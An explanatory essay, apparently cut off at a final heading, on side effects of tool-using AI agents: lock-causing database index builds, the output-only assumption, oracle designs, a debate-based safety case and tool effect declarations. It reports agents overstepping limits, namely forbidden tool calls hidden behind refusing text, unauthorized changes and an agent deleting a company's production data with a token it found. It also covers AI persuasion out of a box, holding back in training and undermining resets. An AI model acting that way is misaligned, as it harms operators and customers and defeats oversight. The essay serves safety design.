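# Side effects of AI systems that act before they answer, and how to identify and forecast them

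## What an AI system changes before it gives its answer

A side effect of an AI system is a change that its actions cause and that nobody asked it to make. The subject mainly concerns agents, which are AI systems that complete a task by taking a series of actions and observing the result of each. Most agents today are language models with tools attached. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha et al., 2026) uses a minimal version, in which the model receives a list of tools and can reply with either ordinary text or a structured request to one of them, known as a tool call. A tool call makes other software or equipment do something, such as run a program, change a record or start a laboratory instrument. The agent takes in the result, chooses its next call, and eventually stops and writes an answer.

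When an AI system has tools, the calls it makes before answering can alter records, machines and other people's working day, and the answer may not mention any of this. People mostly judge these systems by their answers, which is sensible when a system can only write, but whoever deploys an agent also needs to work out what it will change while producing its answers.

### One question, two runs

A shop keeps its orders in a database. The monthly sales report has become slow, and the manager asks an agent whether an index on order date or one on product sold would speed it up more. An index is a lookup structure that the database stores alongside a table so that it can find the right rows without reading all of them. Before answering, the agent builds each index, runs the report and times it.

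In one run, the AI system adds an index on the order date to a copy of the database. In another, it adds the index to the live database that takes customers' orders, and no order goes through for twelve minutes. It ends both runs with the same correct statement, that the index makes the report faster.

The shop is an invented example of an ordinary mechanism. According to the manual page for the *CREATE INDEX* command in PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, a standard index build locks the table against writes until it finishes. Customers can still browse, but every attempt to add or change an order waits. On very large tables, the wait can last many hours. In the live run, the agent used a standard command for its usual purpose, nothing malfunctioned, and the agent broke no rule it had been given.

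The shop can undo part of this. An action is reversible if someone can undo its effects within a stated time and cost. A single command removes the index, but no database command can recover the sales lost when some customers gave up during the twelve minutes and bought elsewhere. Whether building an index counts as reversible therefore depends on which of its effects one includes.

### Why the agent had to build anything

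The agent could have tried to answer without changing either database. PostgreSQL's *EXPLAIN* command shows the database's estimate of how much work a query will take, without running it. Microsoft's Database Tuning Advisor, a commercial tool for choosing indexes, estimates how much work a query would take with indexes that do not yet exist. Both methods have almost no side effects.

The estimates can be wrong about which index is faster. *Evaluating the Practical Effectiveness of LLM-Driven Index Tuning on Microsoft SQL Server* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) timed queries using the Advisor's indexes and indexes recommended by the language model GPT-5. For one query from a real customer, the Advisor's choice had the lower estimated cost (34 against 41, in the database's own units), but the query took 111 seconds with it and 4 seconds with GPT-5's choice. Across the queries where GPT-5's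 indexes ran faster, the estimates consistently favoured the Advisor's. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often estimates mislead in general, but they do show that a person can't safely rely on the estimate to know which index is faster. GPT-5's own judgment doesn't settle the question either, because its recommendations varied widely in quality when it was asked the same thing five times, and some slowed queries until they hit the five-minute limit.

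So the information the manager wants may not exist anywhere until somebody builds the indexes and runs the report. Many other questions also can't be answered by looking something up. If nobody has tested whether a new compound binds to a protein, an agent has to run an experiment to find out, and an experiment is an action. Even EXPLAIN, the tool for checking the database's guesses, executes the statement when used with its ANALYZE option. PostgreSQL's manual warns that although EXPLAIN throws away the rows, "other side effects of the statement will happen as usual". Wang and colleagues call for better ways of validating recommended indexes because building indexes and running the workload "can be expensive and disruptive". They suggest branching, in which the database makes a separate version of itself for the trial, roughly as the copy run does.

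### Through readers, through actions, through computing

Running an AI system can change the world in three ways. People can read the answer and act on it, as when the manager permanently installs the recommended index. The system can act before it answers, as when it locks the orders table. The computation also uses processor time, disk capacity and electricity, and gives off heat, even if the system makes no tool calls.

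Actions and computing are easy to confuse, and the index shows how they come apart. PostgreSQL has an option, CONCURRENTLY, that builds an index without locking out writes. Had the agent used it on the live database, orders would have continued. But the option makes the database scan the table twice and wait for other transactions, which is more work in total, and PostgreSQL's manual notes that the extra load might slow other operations. An agent can avoid the stall and still slow down the shop. (If the build fails, it also leaves behind an invalid index, which queries ignore and the database nevertheless has to keep updating.)

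AI systems can put a considerable load on databases, because exploring the data helps them succeed. In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) recorded 44 runs in which OpenAI's o3 model answered questions that needed data from two databases. The model sent an average of nearly 13 queries per run. Little more than one of these attempted the whole problem; the rest explored the data or tested part of a solution. In a separate test, success rates rose by between 14% and 70% as the models made more attempts. Much of the work was repeated, as distinct pieces of query often made up less than 10–20% of the total across 50 independent attempts at the same task. One such query harms nobody, but a large number of agents sending them to a database that other people depend on might. The case studies counted queries and did not measure delays to other users.

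### The output-only assumption

The output-only assumption is that an AI system affects the world only through the answer it returns. Of the three routes by which a system can affect the world, the assumption includes the people who read the answer but leaves out the actions the system takes and the computing it does.

Formally, a system receives a question x and returns an answer y, and a judge scores it with some function f(x, y). A clean instance comes from jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, where an agent A produces y and an overseer B gives it the reward B(y). There y is the agent's single action, and whatever A did to arrive at it stays outside the reward. (The worry in that article is a different one, whether B knows enough to judge y at all.)

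Now let a₁, …, aₙ be the actions the system takes before it answers, counting its use of computing resources among them. With the starting state of the world and everyone else's behaviour held fixed, what happens is

outcome = g(x, a₁, …, aₙ, y).

The output-only assumption is that a system's actions affect the outcome only through its answer. If two sequences of actions end in the same answer to the same question, g has the same value for both, so the outcome can be written as a function h(x, y) of the question x and the answer y.

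The shop is a counterexample. Both runs have the same x, the manager's question, and the same y, the sentence about the order date. Their actions differ, and their outcomes differ by twelve minutes of orders. But a function returns only one value for each input, so f(x, y) is the same for both runs, whatever f is. Using a more careful human judge, a stronger model as judge or a longer marking scheme only changes f. If the judge scores the same input differently each time, the scores for both runs come from the same distribution, so averaging many judgments will not separate the runs.

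If the manager adds "use only the copy" to the question, this may well change what the agent does, but the judge still cannot tell whether the agent complied. Asking the agent to describe its actions in the answer is more promising, since the two runs may then return different answers. This works only to the extent that the description is true and complete, because a live run whose answer describes a copy run gets the copy run's score. To separate the runs reliably, the judge needs evidence about a₁, …, aₙ that does not come from the answer, such as a log of the tool calls.

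The consequences are worse in training than in marking. Suppose the copy is a week old, and testing on it yields the right answer 95% of the time, while testing on the live database does so 98% of the time. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, the expected reward is 0.95 for using the copy and 0.98 for using the live database. Training that raises the expected reward will push towards the live database, because the reward doesn't take the stalled orders into account. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) makes the general point with a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because an objective that covers only one aspect of the room implicitly gives no weight to anything else in it. Under such an objective, even a tiny gain on the task justifies a large disruption.

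### Practices that rely on it

Developers commonly train agents by rewarding a correct final answer, which leaves the tool calls unscored. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion (2026)* added a penalty of 0.05 per call to the reward for correct answers. In a model with about 7 billion parameters, the average number of calls fell from 6.83 to 2.77, with comparable accuracy. More than half the calls were evidently unnecessary, and the answer-only reward had not discouraged them. The penalty makes the score depend on the actions, but only on how many there are. The copy run and the live run make the same number of calls, so they would still get the same score.

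Filtering only a model's final text assumes that the text reflects what the model did. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models with mock tools in regulated fields such as pharmaceuticals and finance, using requests designed to elicit forbidden actions. In some runs, the model made a forbidden call but declined the request in its final text. This still happened in 219 runs where the model was told to verify authorization before every call. That is a small share of the study's 17,420 runs, but a filter that reads only the text would pass all 219. Gupta and colleagues took harmful requests that five open models had refused in chat and posed them again with tools available. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of them then led to an unsafe call. The second version also named the tools, so the wording may account for some of the difference.

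Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, point out that GAIA, a well-known benchmark for AI assistants, scores only whether the final answer matches the reference answer. They also cite an observation that some tests of web-browsing agents give a zero both to an agent that holds back and to one that leaks the user's credit card details.

Some newer benchmarks also inspect the final state of a database, which is an improvement but still leaves gaps. *Task Success Is Not Enough (2026)* covers 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Of the runs that reached the goal, 12.8% also made a change that the user had not authorized. The paper also gives a lower figure, 4.1%, which is probably the better one to rely on because many of the tasks were deliberately ambiguous.

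For those tasks, the correct action was to ask the user first, so the benchmark set no goal to check and counted every run as having met its goal. The 4.1% covers only the tasks that had a goal to check.

*Beyond Task Completion (2026)* calls the general pattern "corrupt success", meaning that the agent reached a correct final state by breaking a mandatory rule. *Willful Disobedience (2026)* reports a far higher rate, with at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 perfectly scored runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But one frequent violation was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which doesn't necessarily change the database. A check of the final state would also miss the lost orders in the shop example. If the agent removes both indexes when it finishes, the live database looks much as it should, because an order that a customer couldn't place leaves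 no row.

### When the assumption is good enough

For many systems the output-only assumption is a fair approximation, and its error can be defined. For a given question and answer, the error is the largest difference in value between any two outcomes the system could produce by acting differently before it answers. For a language model with no tools, or with only a calculator, the error is tiny. For an agent that can reach nothing except a disposable copy of the database, it is small and consists mostly of computing time. If the same agent has a password to the live database, the error is at least the value of twelve minutes of orders, even if its answers are just as good as before. The error depends on what the system can reach, and a record of accurate answers is no evidence of its size.

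Amodei and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2016. They wrote that systems which only output a recommendation, such as speech systems, typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm compared with those that directly control something like an industrial process. People can still act on a bad recommendation, but someone judging the system's answers has some chance of catching that harm. Whether a designer can keep a useful system in the first group by confining it to answering questions is a separate problem.

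A system that can only read is usually safe too, apart from the load it creates. But opening a message can send a read receipt, and some laboratory tests use up the sample, as Zhang (2026) notes in *Seen Is Set in Stone*. Zhang tested whether models allow for such effects, using puzzles in which the player may travel back in time and change one thing, except that whatever the player has already read stays true. Four of the five models read a record they should have left alone in 28% to 72% of the games. For three of those four, the rate fell to 6% or less when every record carried a reminder that reading it could make some changes impossible. The puzzles are artificial and don't measure how often reading matters in ordinary work, but they suggest that models tend to assume reading has no side effects unless something reminds them otherwise at the point of reading.

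## Deciding whether the system can be limited to answering

A designer can try to make the output-only assumption true by building a system that can act only by giving its answer. Writers on AI safety call such a system an oracle. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes it as a confined AI with no physical manipulators, which people can reach only through text messages. If the confinement holds, the system only computes before it answers, so nobody has to forecast what else it will do.

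The paper gives several reasons to build an oracle. Confinement prevents every harm that the oracle would need equipment to cause. People with opposed values can still agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. Developers can also add precautions, such as resetting the oracle after each run or checking a random sample of its answers after it has given them. The remaining risk is that the oracle could use its answers to persuade readers to do something harmful. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played the part of a boxed AI and persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out in three of five trials, although each gatekeeper stood to earn $10 by refusing.

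*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) tries to remove the danger posed by an oracle's answer. In its deliberately pessimistic model, the oracle receives a question and picks one output, and at least one of the available outputs leads to its release and earns the highest possible reward. A system that maximises reward will pick that output. The paper proposes two designs that prevent this, the counterfactual oracle and the low-bandwidth oracle.

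### The counterfactual oracle

Someone asks for a number F that nobody knows yet, such as a company's profit next quarter, and the oracle writes down a prediction o. Usually the system then shuts down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people read o. Occasionally, say one time in a hundred, chance brings about an erasure. In that case nobody ever reads o, and an automatic system waits for the true value of F and scores the prediction against it. The reward is

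R = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. Minus the squared error is one such rule, and with it the expected reward is

−P(E) · [ Var(F | E) + (o − E[F | E])² ].

When an erasure occurs, nobody reads o, so o cannot affect F or its variance. The oracle's best choice is therefore to set o to E[F | E], an honest forecast of what will happen if nobody reads the forecast. A manipulative message cannot increase the reward, because people only read messages in episodes where the reward is fixed at zero.

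Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the published prediction was 6. As intended, the network's error fell to zero in the erasure episodes and stayed above zero in the public ones.

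The design needs a scoring system that the oracle can't manipulate, a question precise enough to score automatically, and someone to find out the true answer after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle's answer is informative only if people test the treatment whenever an erasure occurs. Using an oracle that has no equipment can therefore still require people to carry out an experiment.

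### The low-bandwidth oracle

Here people always read the answer, but the oracle must choose it from a short list that its designers believe to be harmless. In the extreme case, the list is just "yes" and "no". The reward can depend on later events. For example, if the oracle is asked which of N shares will do best next week and its choice ranks r-th, the reward can be (N − r)/(N − 1), which is 1 for the best share and 0 for the worst.

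An oracle's answer can bring about what it predicts if people act on it, as when investors buy the share the oracle named. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives it.

Both designs assume that the reward is episodic, meaning that the oracle acts only to raise its reward for the current question, regardless of what happens afterwards. Otherwise it could give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous in combination. Several oracles could do the same. Suppose a question has 1,024 possible answers, so that an answer takes 10 bits, and the designers trust no message longer than 5 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe only if they can score the first half before asking for the second. If they have to wait for both halves before scoring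 either, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message.

### Objections to oracles, and replies

A developer can easily write a reward that stops at the end of an episode, but showing that the trained system ignores what comes later is much harder. A system that answers well now in order to influence later questions may look identical throughout training to one that ignores them. In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Rubi and Johannes think it plausible that training produces short-sighted oracles by default, but they found no method that could guarantee or check this.

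Users can also undermine the counterfactual design by responding to an erasure with the same question to a second oracle. The first oracle is then predicting a world in which people have read the second one's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this. Rubi and Johannes doubt that people who need an answer would obey, since they could rephrase the question and try again. They also describe a case that no single user can prevent, in which two companies each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores the effect of its own forecast but accounts for the effect of the other's, so the two can still settle on a self-fulfilling forecast. To avoid this, the oracles would have to predict a world in which oracles can't exist, and Rubi and Johannes know of no way to train for that.

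Heitzig (2026) makes a simpler objection in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*. Once someone has read the answer, the premise that nobody reads it is false, so the forecast describes a situation that didn't occur. For the fictional company, the counterfactual forecast is 6, but the actual profit is 7.8. The only forecast that would come true once published is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

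Asking for a forecast that comes true brings back the original danger, because some questions have several such forecasts. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and investors will see the answer. Announcing either 10% or 90% would make that figure correct, so an oracle that picks one is deciding the company's future. Heitzig's remedy is to report a range, fixed by a rule laid down in advance, which leaves the oracle nothing to choose but makes the answer vaguer. For simple questions, the range runs from what would happen with no forecast to the self-fulfilling value that repeated forecasting would reach. For the fictional company, this range is 6 to 10.5. The counterfactual question still has supporters, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) includes it in a proposal for an AI that only predicts.

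### When the system has to experiment first

Those objections all concern how an answer affects its readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume perfect confinement and model the output as the system's only action. In the earlier notation, where the outcome is g(x, a₁, …, aₙ, y), they deal with y and assume there are no a's. Their designs depend on the system being limited to its output but don't enforce that limit.

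Suppose the shop's manager gives a counterfactual oracle a password to the live database. An erasure hides the sentence about the order date, but it doesn't restore twelve minutes of lost orders. The reward also fails, because the variance in the formula was beyond the oracle's control only as long as the oracle couldn't affect F. If it can act before answering, an honest forecast has an expected score of −Var(F | E, a), where a stands for those actions, and the system can raise this score by making F more predictable. Asked how many orders the shop will take tomorrow, it would do best to lock the orders table all day and predict zero, which would be an honest and exactly correct forecast.

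Restricting the system to a short list of answers doesn't prevent side effects either. The manager's question has only two possible answers, "date" and "product", so the answer carries at most one bit of information. The system returns "date" whether it runs on the copy or on the live database. But every tool call also sends a message to the outside world, often a long one, and the list of allowed answers doesn't restrict those messages.

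### One copy answers, another experiments

A designer who needs experiments can restrict where they happen. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe such an arrangement in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, written for the UK AI Security Institute. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs is a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet. The setting is an AI company that uses a somewhat superhuman system for its own research and runs two copies of it.

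One copy helps the developers think up, rank and design research projects by talking with them, and it can't run code. The developers log and monitor the conversations, partly to catch attempts at manipulation. The other copy works in a datacentre with no external connection. Developers send in a question, and the agent may use the machines in any way for a fixed period, such as 12 hours. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. The sketch allows the agent any number of side effects inside the datacentre, but it can do harm outside only through what it sends back or by escaping.

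The company also has to trust the paper, and the sketch relies on debate for this. In Buhl and colleagues' version, one AI system breaks its argument for an answer into smaller claims, and a second assigns a probability to each. A model trained to imitate human judges decides the outcome, which determines the rewards. Buhl and colleagues hope this makes honest answers the winning strategy. After deployment, the company keeps running debates on every answer and every action in the datacentre, and regularly retrains the system on the results. It accepts a finished paper only if the paper passes a set number of further debates.

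The safety case then needs four claims:

1. Training has found nearly the best way to play the debate game.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. Retraining keeps that fraction below some limit ε during use.
4. Errors at rate ε can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much damage as it could, and ask how many bad actions, Z, it would take to sabotage the research. In a hypothetical example, an agent that takes 10,000 actions in a run with an error rate of 0.1% will take about 10 bad ones. The run is probably safe if sabotage requires 50 bad actions, but almost every run is dangerous if it requires only one. The reset matters because it stops bad actions from accumulating across runs.

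Buhl and colleagues list ways in which this could fail. The agent might interfere with the reset, or separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they use the same model. Papers that are misleading without being false might pass every debate. The largest gap is in the first claim, because no known method shows that a model isn't holding back its best strategies during training. Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet make a strong argument of this kind. A company could still use an offline datacentre, whatever it thinks of the training method, because the physical arrangement doesn't depend on debate.

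### The low-stakes condition

The whole argument requires a low-stakes setting, a condition Buhl and colleagues take from the researcher Paul Christiano. Let ρ be the largest loss any single decision could cause, and k the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results. The setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at stake.

If the worst decision could lose £1,000 and the system makes 50 decisions between retrainings, then ρk is £50,000. A company with £10 million at stake could probably accept losing that much, but a small shop could not. If the training objective is perfect, the total loss over T decisions, compared with a system that always decides as intended, should grow no faster than ρk√T. Ignoring a constant factor, this limit is £5 million over 10,000 decisions (£500 per decision) and £50 million over a million decisions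 (£50 per decision). The average loss falls because the system keeps learning from its mistakes.

The bound stops being useful if a single irreversible action can cause a large enough loss. Suppose one of the 50 decisions could delete the company's only copy of research data worth £5 million. Then ρ is £5 million and ρk is £250 million, far more than the company has to lose. Retraining after every decision reduces k to 1 but still leaves £5 million at risk, because retraining can't recover deleted data. The company has to reduce ρ instead, by removing the system's permission to delete the data or by keeping a second copy. Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument fails in high-stakes settings. They suggest extending it, for example by debating candidate actions before the system carries any of them out.

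The estimate of ρ is only as accurate as the list of losses used to calculate it. For building an index on the shop's live database, that list should include stalled orders, which people may not think of until they happen. If the manager counts only wrong answers, building the index seems to risk little more than a slow report.

### What is lost without experiments

If models could predict how experiments turn out, we would lose little by forbidding experiments. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* Three language models proposed and carried out 288 changes to machine-learning programs across eight tasks, such as identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. Five leading models then predicted the score after each change, given the task, the current code and its score, and the proposed edit. After exclusions,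 269 changes remained.

The best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction of the change right 82% of the time, and its predictions shared about half their variance with the actual results (R² = 0.49). All five models underestimated large effects. When the actual improvement was two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2. Its accuracy varied widely by task, with an R² of 0.94 for spotting toxic comments and 0.39 for dog breeds. Under a simple statistical model, a team that tested only the idea Opus 5.5 predicted would work best would get about 70% of the gain from the best idea. Bansal and colleagues conclude that predictions can help people choose which experiments to run but can't yet replace running them.

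Models are getting better at predicting experimental results. *TasteVal* (2026) also asked models to predict the scores of machine-learning experiments, and found that they have closed half the gap between the error of a naive guess, which repeats the previous score, and the error that no predictor could avoid. If the trend continues, future models will have closed 90% of it by October 2030. Failures are harder to predict. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) examined forecasts of how training runs will develop, and found no method that reliably distinguishes runs that will eventually fail from healthy ones. All three studies concern machine learning, where the experiment is itself a program that the model can read, so they provide little evidence about predictions involving chemistry or customers.

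In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues more broadly against the restriction. He holds that systems which can act will also learn and reason better, because they can choose which data to gather and how long to keep looking, and that they would therefore outcompete answer-only systems commercially. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* traces this dispute to 2012, when Holden Karnofsky argued that an advanced AI would by default be a tool that people consult. In machine-learning research, at least, practice has moved toward agents, and Bansal and colleagues describe agents that increasingly run experiments from start to finish. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a system asked for the best plan may recommend putting itself in charge, since it is one of the most capable resources its owner has. This seems a weaker objection, because the owner can reject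 the recommendation.

These arguments show that the restriction has practical drawbacks, not that it is unsafe. They also leave out the risk that somebody may still run the experiment. An answer-only system can advise the manager to test an index on the order date, and if the manager pastes the suggested command into the live database, customers wait the same twelve minutes. The restriction gives a person the chance to notice the problem first, but its value depends on whether that person knows what to look for.

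### Questions that settle the choice

For a particular task, the choice mostly comes down to four questions, best asked in this order.

1. Does the information already exist somewhere that the system can read, or can the system work it out from what it has? If so, as with summarising reports or checking a proof, limiting it to answers costs little and removes nearly all the risk from its actions.
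2. If not, would a prediction be good enough? Being right about the direction 82% of the time is useful for deciding which of twenty experiments to run first. It is no basis for declaring a drug safe.
3. If someone has to run the experiment, can it happen in a place that people can throw away afterwards, and will the result still hold outside? A copy of the database will probably show which index is faster. No copy of the shop's customers exists on which to test a price rise.
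4. If the experiment has to touch the real thing, how much could the worst single action lose, and how many actions will the system take before anyone can step in? If the product of the two is more than the owner can afford, or if one action could cause a large and permanent loss, the system should only propose the experiment, and a person who understands the risk should decide whether to run it.

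## Listing the ways the system can affect the world

Estimating how much damage an agent's worst action could do requires a list of the things it can affect. Its tools are the easiest place to start, because someone chose them and documented the inputs each one accepts. But an agent can also reach things that aren't in any tool description, and several of the worst accidents of 2026 happened that way.

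### Declaring what each tool does

A tool description usually contains the tool's name, a one-sentence explanation and the arguments to supply. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) add a declaration of how a call affects the world. They built EffectWorld, a simulated office assistant and online shop in which every tool has one of four effect types, each of which implies a rule of conduct.

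| Type | What a call does | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes a result from its arguments alone | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Skip it if the value is already known |
| Read | Looks at the state without changing it | Find calendar events | Don't repeat it unless a write has come in between |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Move an event | Read the current state first |
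| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Delete an event, send an email, pay for an order | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

A call's consequence determines whether it is a write or destructive. Sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, but it counts as destructive because the recipients will have read it.

Each tool also has an idempotence flag, which records whether calling the tool twice leaves the same state as calling it once. Cancelling an order is idempotent, although it is destructive. Creating a calendar event isn't, since a second call creates a second event. Finally, each tool has a footprint, the set of resources that a call reads and writes. The footprint depends on the arguments, so moving event 12 reads and writes only event 12, while a search of the calendar reads every event.

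With these declarations, Kovalenko and Redchych can define a safe run exactly. A run is effect-safe if

- every destructive call follows a proposal that the user confirmed,
- the agent never repeats a write that isn't idempotent, and
- the agent reads the relevant state before every write.

A program checks this by replaying the calls against the declarations, so no person or model has to judge the run.

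### The tools in the index example

The shop's agent from the earlier example might make these calls while it looks for the faster index.

| Call | Type | Idempotent? | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out last month's dates | Pure | Yes | Nothing | Nothing |
| EXPLAIN, without ANALYZE | Read | Yes | Table statistics | Nothing |
| Run the sales report on the copy | Read | Yes | The copy's orders | Nothing |
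| Build an index on the copy | Write | If the command names the index | The copy's orders | The copy's indexes |
| Build an index on the live database | Destructive | If the command names the index | Live orders | Live indexes |

(PostgreSQL makes up a name when the command doesn't give one, so a repeated command adds a second, identical index.)

The live build in the last row is hard to classify. A developer thinking about the mechanism would declare it a write, because a single command removes the index. The run that stalled the shop for twelve minutes would then be effect-safe, provided the agent had looked at the existing indexes first. If the developer declares the build destructive, the same run fails, because the manager never confirmed it. The verdict therefore depends on whether the developer knew about the lock. The lock doesn't show up in the footprint either, since blocking customers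 from placing orders neither reads nor writes any order. An inventory needs an extra column for what each call stops other people from doing while it runs.

Many agents have a single tool that accepts any database command. Some commands delete whole tables, so the tool must be declared destructive to be safe, and the agent would have to ask permission before every query. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) warns that people who get too many such requests grow used to them. Splitting the tool into a reader, an index builder for the copy and an index builder for the live database makes the declarations informative.

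### Whether models act on the declarations

Kovalenko and Redchych gave 498 office tasks to Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters. Its instructions required confirmation before any irreversible action, but it still made 94 unconfirmed deletions and sends. It asked before two thirds of the deletions but rarely before sending anything. After training on examples of correct runs, the model made no unconfirmed deletions or sends, and its success rate rose from 53% to 99%.

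The online shop had 17 tools that the model had never seen, which made it a test of whether this carried over. Training raised the success rate from 74% to between 79% and 83%, depending on the training data. But it also increased payments, cancellations and refunds made without asking the user, from 7 in 547 tasks to between 24 and 37.

The probable reason is that the model never saw the declarations, only the tools' names, descriptions and arguments. It could learn to ask before deleting an event without learning to ask before irreversible actions in general. Kovalenko and Redchych then tried writing the effects into the tool descriptions and renaming the tools in a third of the office examples. The count fell only from 24 to 19, which may be chance. In three other small models, training raised the count from 1 or 2 to between 6 and 45. But before training, those models completed only 8%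 to 14% of the shop tasks, so they probably had few chances to overspend.

None of the models has more than about 4 billion parameters, and leading models may generalise better. Still, it seems safer to have a separate program enforce the declarations than to trust a model to have learned them. Even then, a confirmation is only as reliable as the user's understanding of the proposal. EffectWorld's simulated user agrees to any proposal it recognises, including one to delete the wrong item, and the checker counts that as confirmed. A real manager might also agree without understanding the proposal if the agent asked, "Shall I add an index on the order date?"

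### What published tools declare

Developers often use tools that other people wrote. Many of these come through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard that lets an AI application call tools offered by separate programs, known as servers. A server can attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool:

- whether it only reads,
- whether its changes are destructive,
- whether a repeated call is safe, and
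- whether it deals with an open world of outside parties.

According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's own account, an application should assume the worst about a tool with no hints.

The hints are only advisory. A server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes the user's files, so applications must treat hints from unknown servers as untrusted. Justin Spahr-Summers, who helped create the protocol, asked during the design how an application could use such a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". The designers let each application decide how much weight to give it.

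Even accurate hints can mislead. MCP contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, and an index is an addition, so a tool that builds one on the live database could correctly be labeled "non-destructive". The hints also describe the tool, not the individual call, so they are the same whether the agent uses the tool on the copy or on the live database, while a footprint would distinguish the two.

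Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, asked every remote server in the official MCP registry for its list of tools, without calling any of them. Just over half replied, listing 98,291 tools in total. Of these, 74% carried at least one hint, but one publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in all four hints on each. Among the remaining tools, 53% carried a hint. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found hints on 41% of 2,766 tools, and every server in its sample had labelled either all of its tools or none. A missing hint therefore usually reflects the developer's habits and is weak evidence about the tool.

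The hint about destructive changes doesn't apply to tools that only read. After excluding those tools, Trofimov and Novikov found that 12.9% of the total had a usable hint, and 3.1% were marked as destructive.

Their larger complaint is that the four hints would be too coarse even if they were complete and truthful. Suppose an agent tries to pay an invoice and the connection drops before the reply arrives. If the agent pays again, it may pay twice. If it asks for a refund, it may get back money that never left the account, and if it carries on, the invoice may remain unpaid. The agent needs a way to find out what happened, or to mark the second request as a repeat of the first so that the service can ignore it. No MCP hint indicates whether the tool offers either. Trofimov and Novikov list eight ways outside effects can go wrong, including this one, and work out what a tool would have to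 provide to rule out each. The hints don't fully express any of these requirements.

Labels on individual tools also can't show the effects of using those tools together. In one of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, and the €1,600 total exceeds the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable.

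### Credentials the agent finds along the way

An agent that can run commands can do anything the passwords and keys within its reach allow. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. News accounts disagree on details. The founder, writing as Crane, gives his own account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

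The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for trying out changes, when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found the API token it needed, a string of characters that authorises requests to a service, in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also permitted deleting volumes. A single request deleted the production data and the backups stored on the same volume in nine seconds. When asked afterwards to explain itself, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, though an explanation produced after the event is weak evidence of what caused it.

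A list of the agent's tools would have included something like "run commands" but not the token, which needed its own entry noting everything it permitted. Crane writes that PocketOS would never have stored the token had anyone known what it permitted. The entry for deleting a volume should also have listed the backups among the things affected, and Railway's documentation did mention that wiping a volume deletes them.

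*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives Railway's side. Crane complains that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace or project, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make this option obvious. Either way, this token could do far more than its purpose required. The accounts also differ on the damage, apparently because they were written at different times. About 30 hours after the deletion, Crane had gone back to a three-month-old backup. Abdelwahab later reported that Railway had recovered all the data.

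The same action also had different effects depending on how someone requested it. When a customer deleted a volume on Railway's website, Railway kept it for 48 hours in case they changed their mind, but when a program sent the request directly, Railway deleted the volume at once. A Railway employee explained this in *Postgress volume lost*, a support forum thread, to a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April. Railway has since added the delay to direct requests, but an inventory should still list each route separately.

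Whoever compiles the list should search every file and setting that the agent can read for passwords, keys and tokens, and record what each one permits. A credential may permit much more than its original purpose requires.

### Shared systems, other people and other agents

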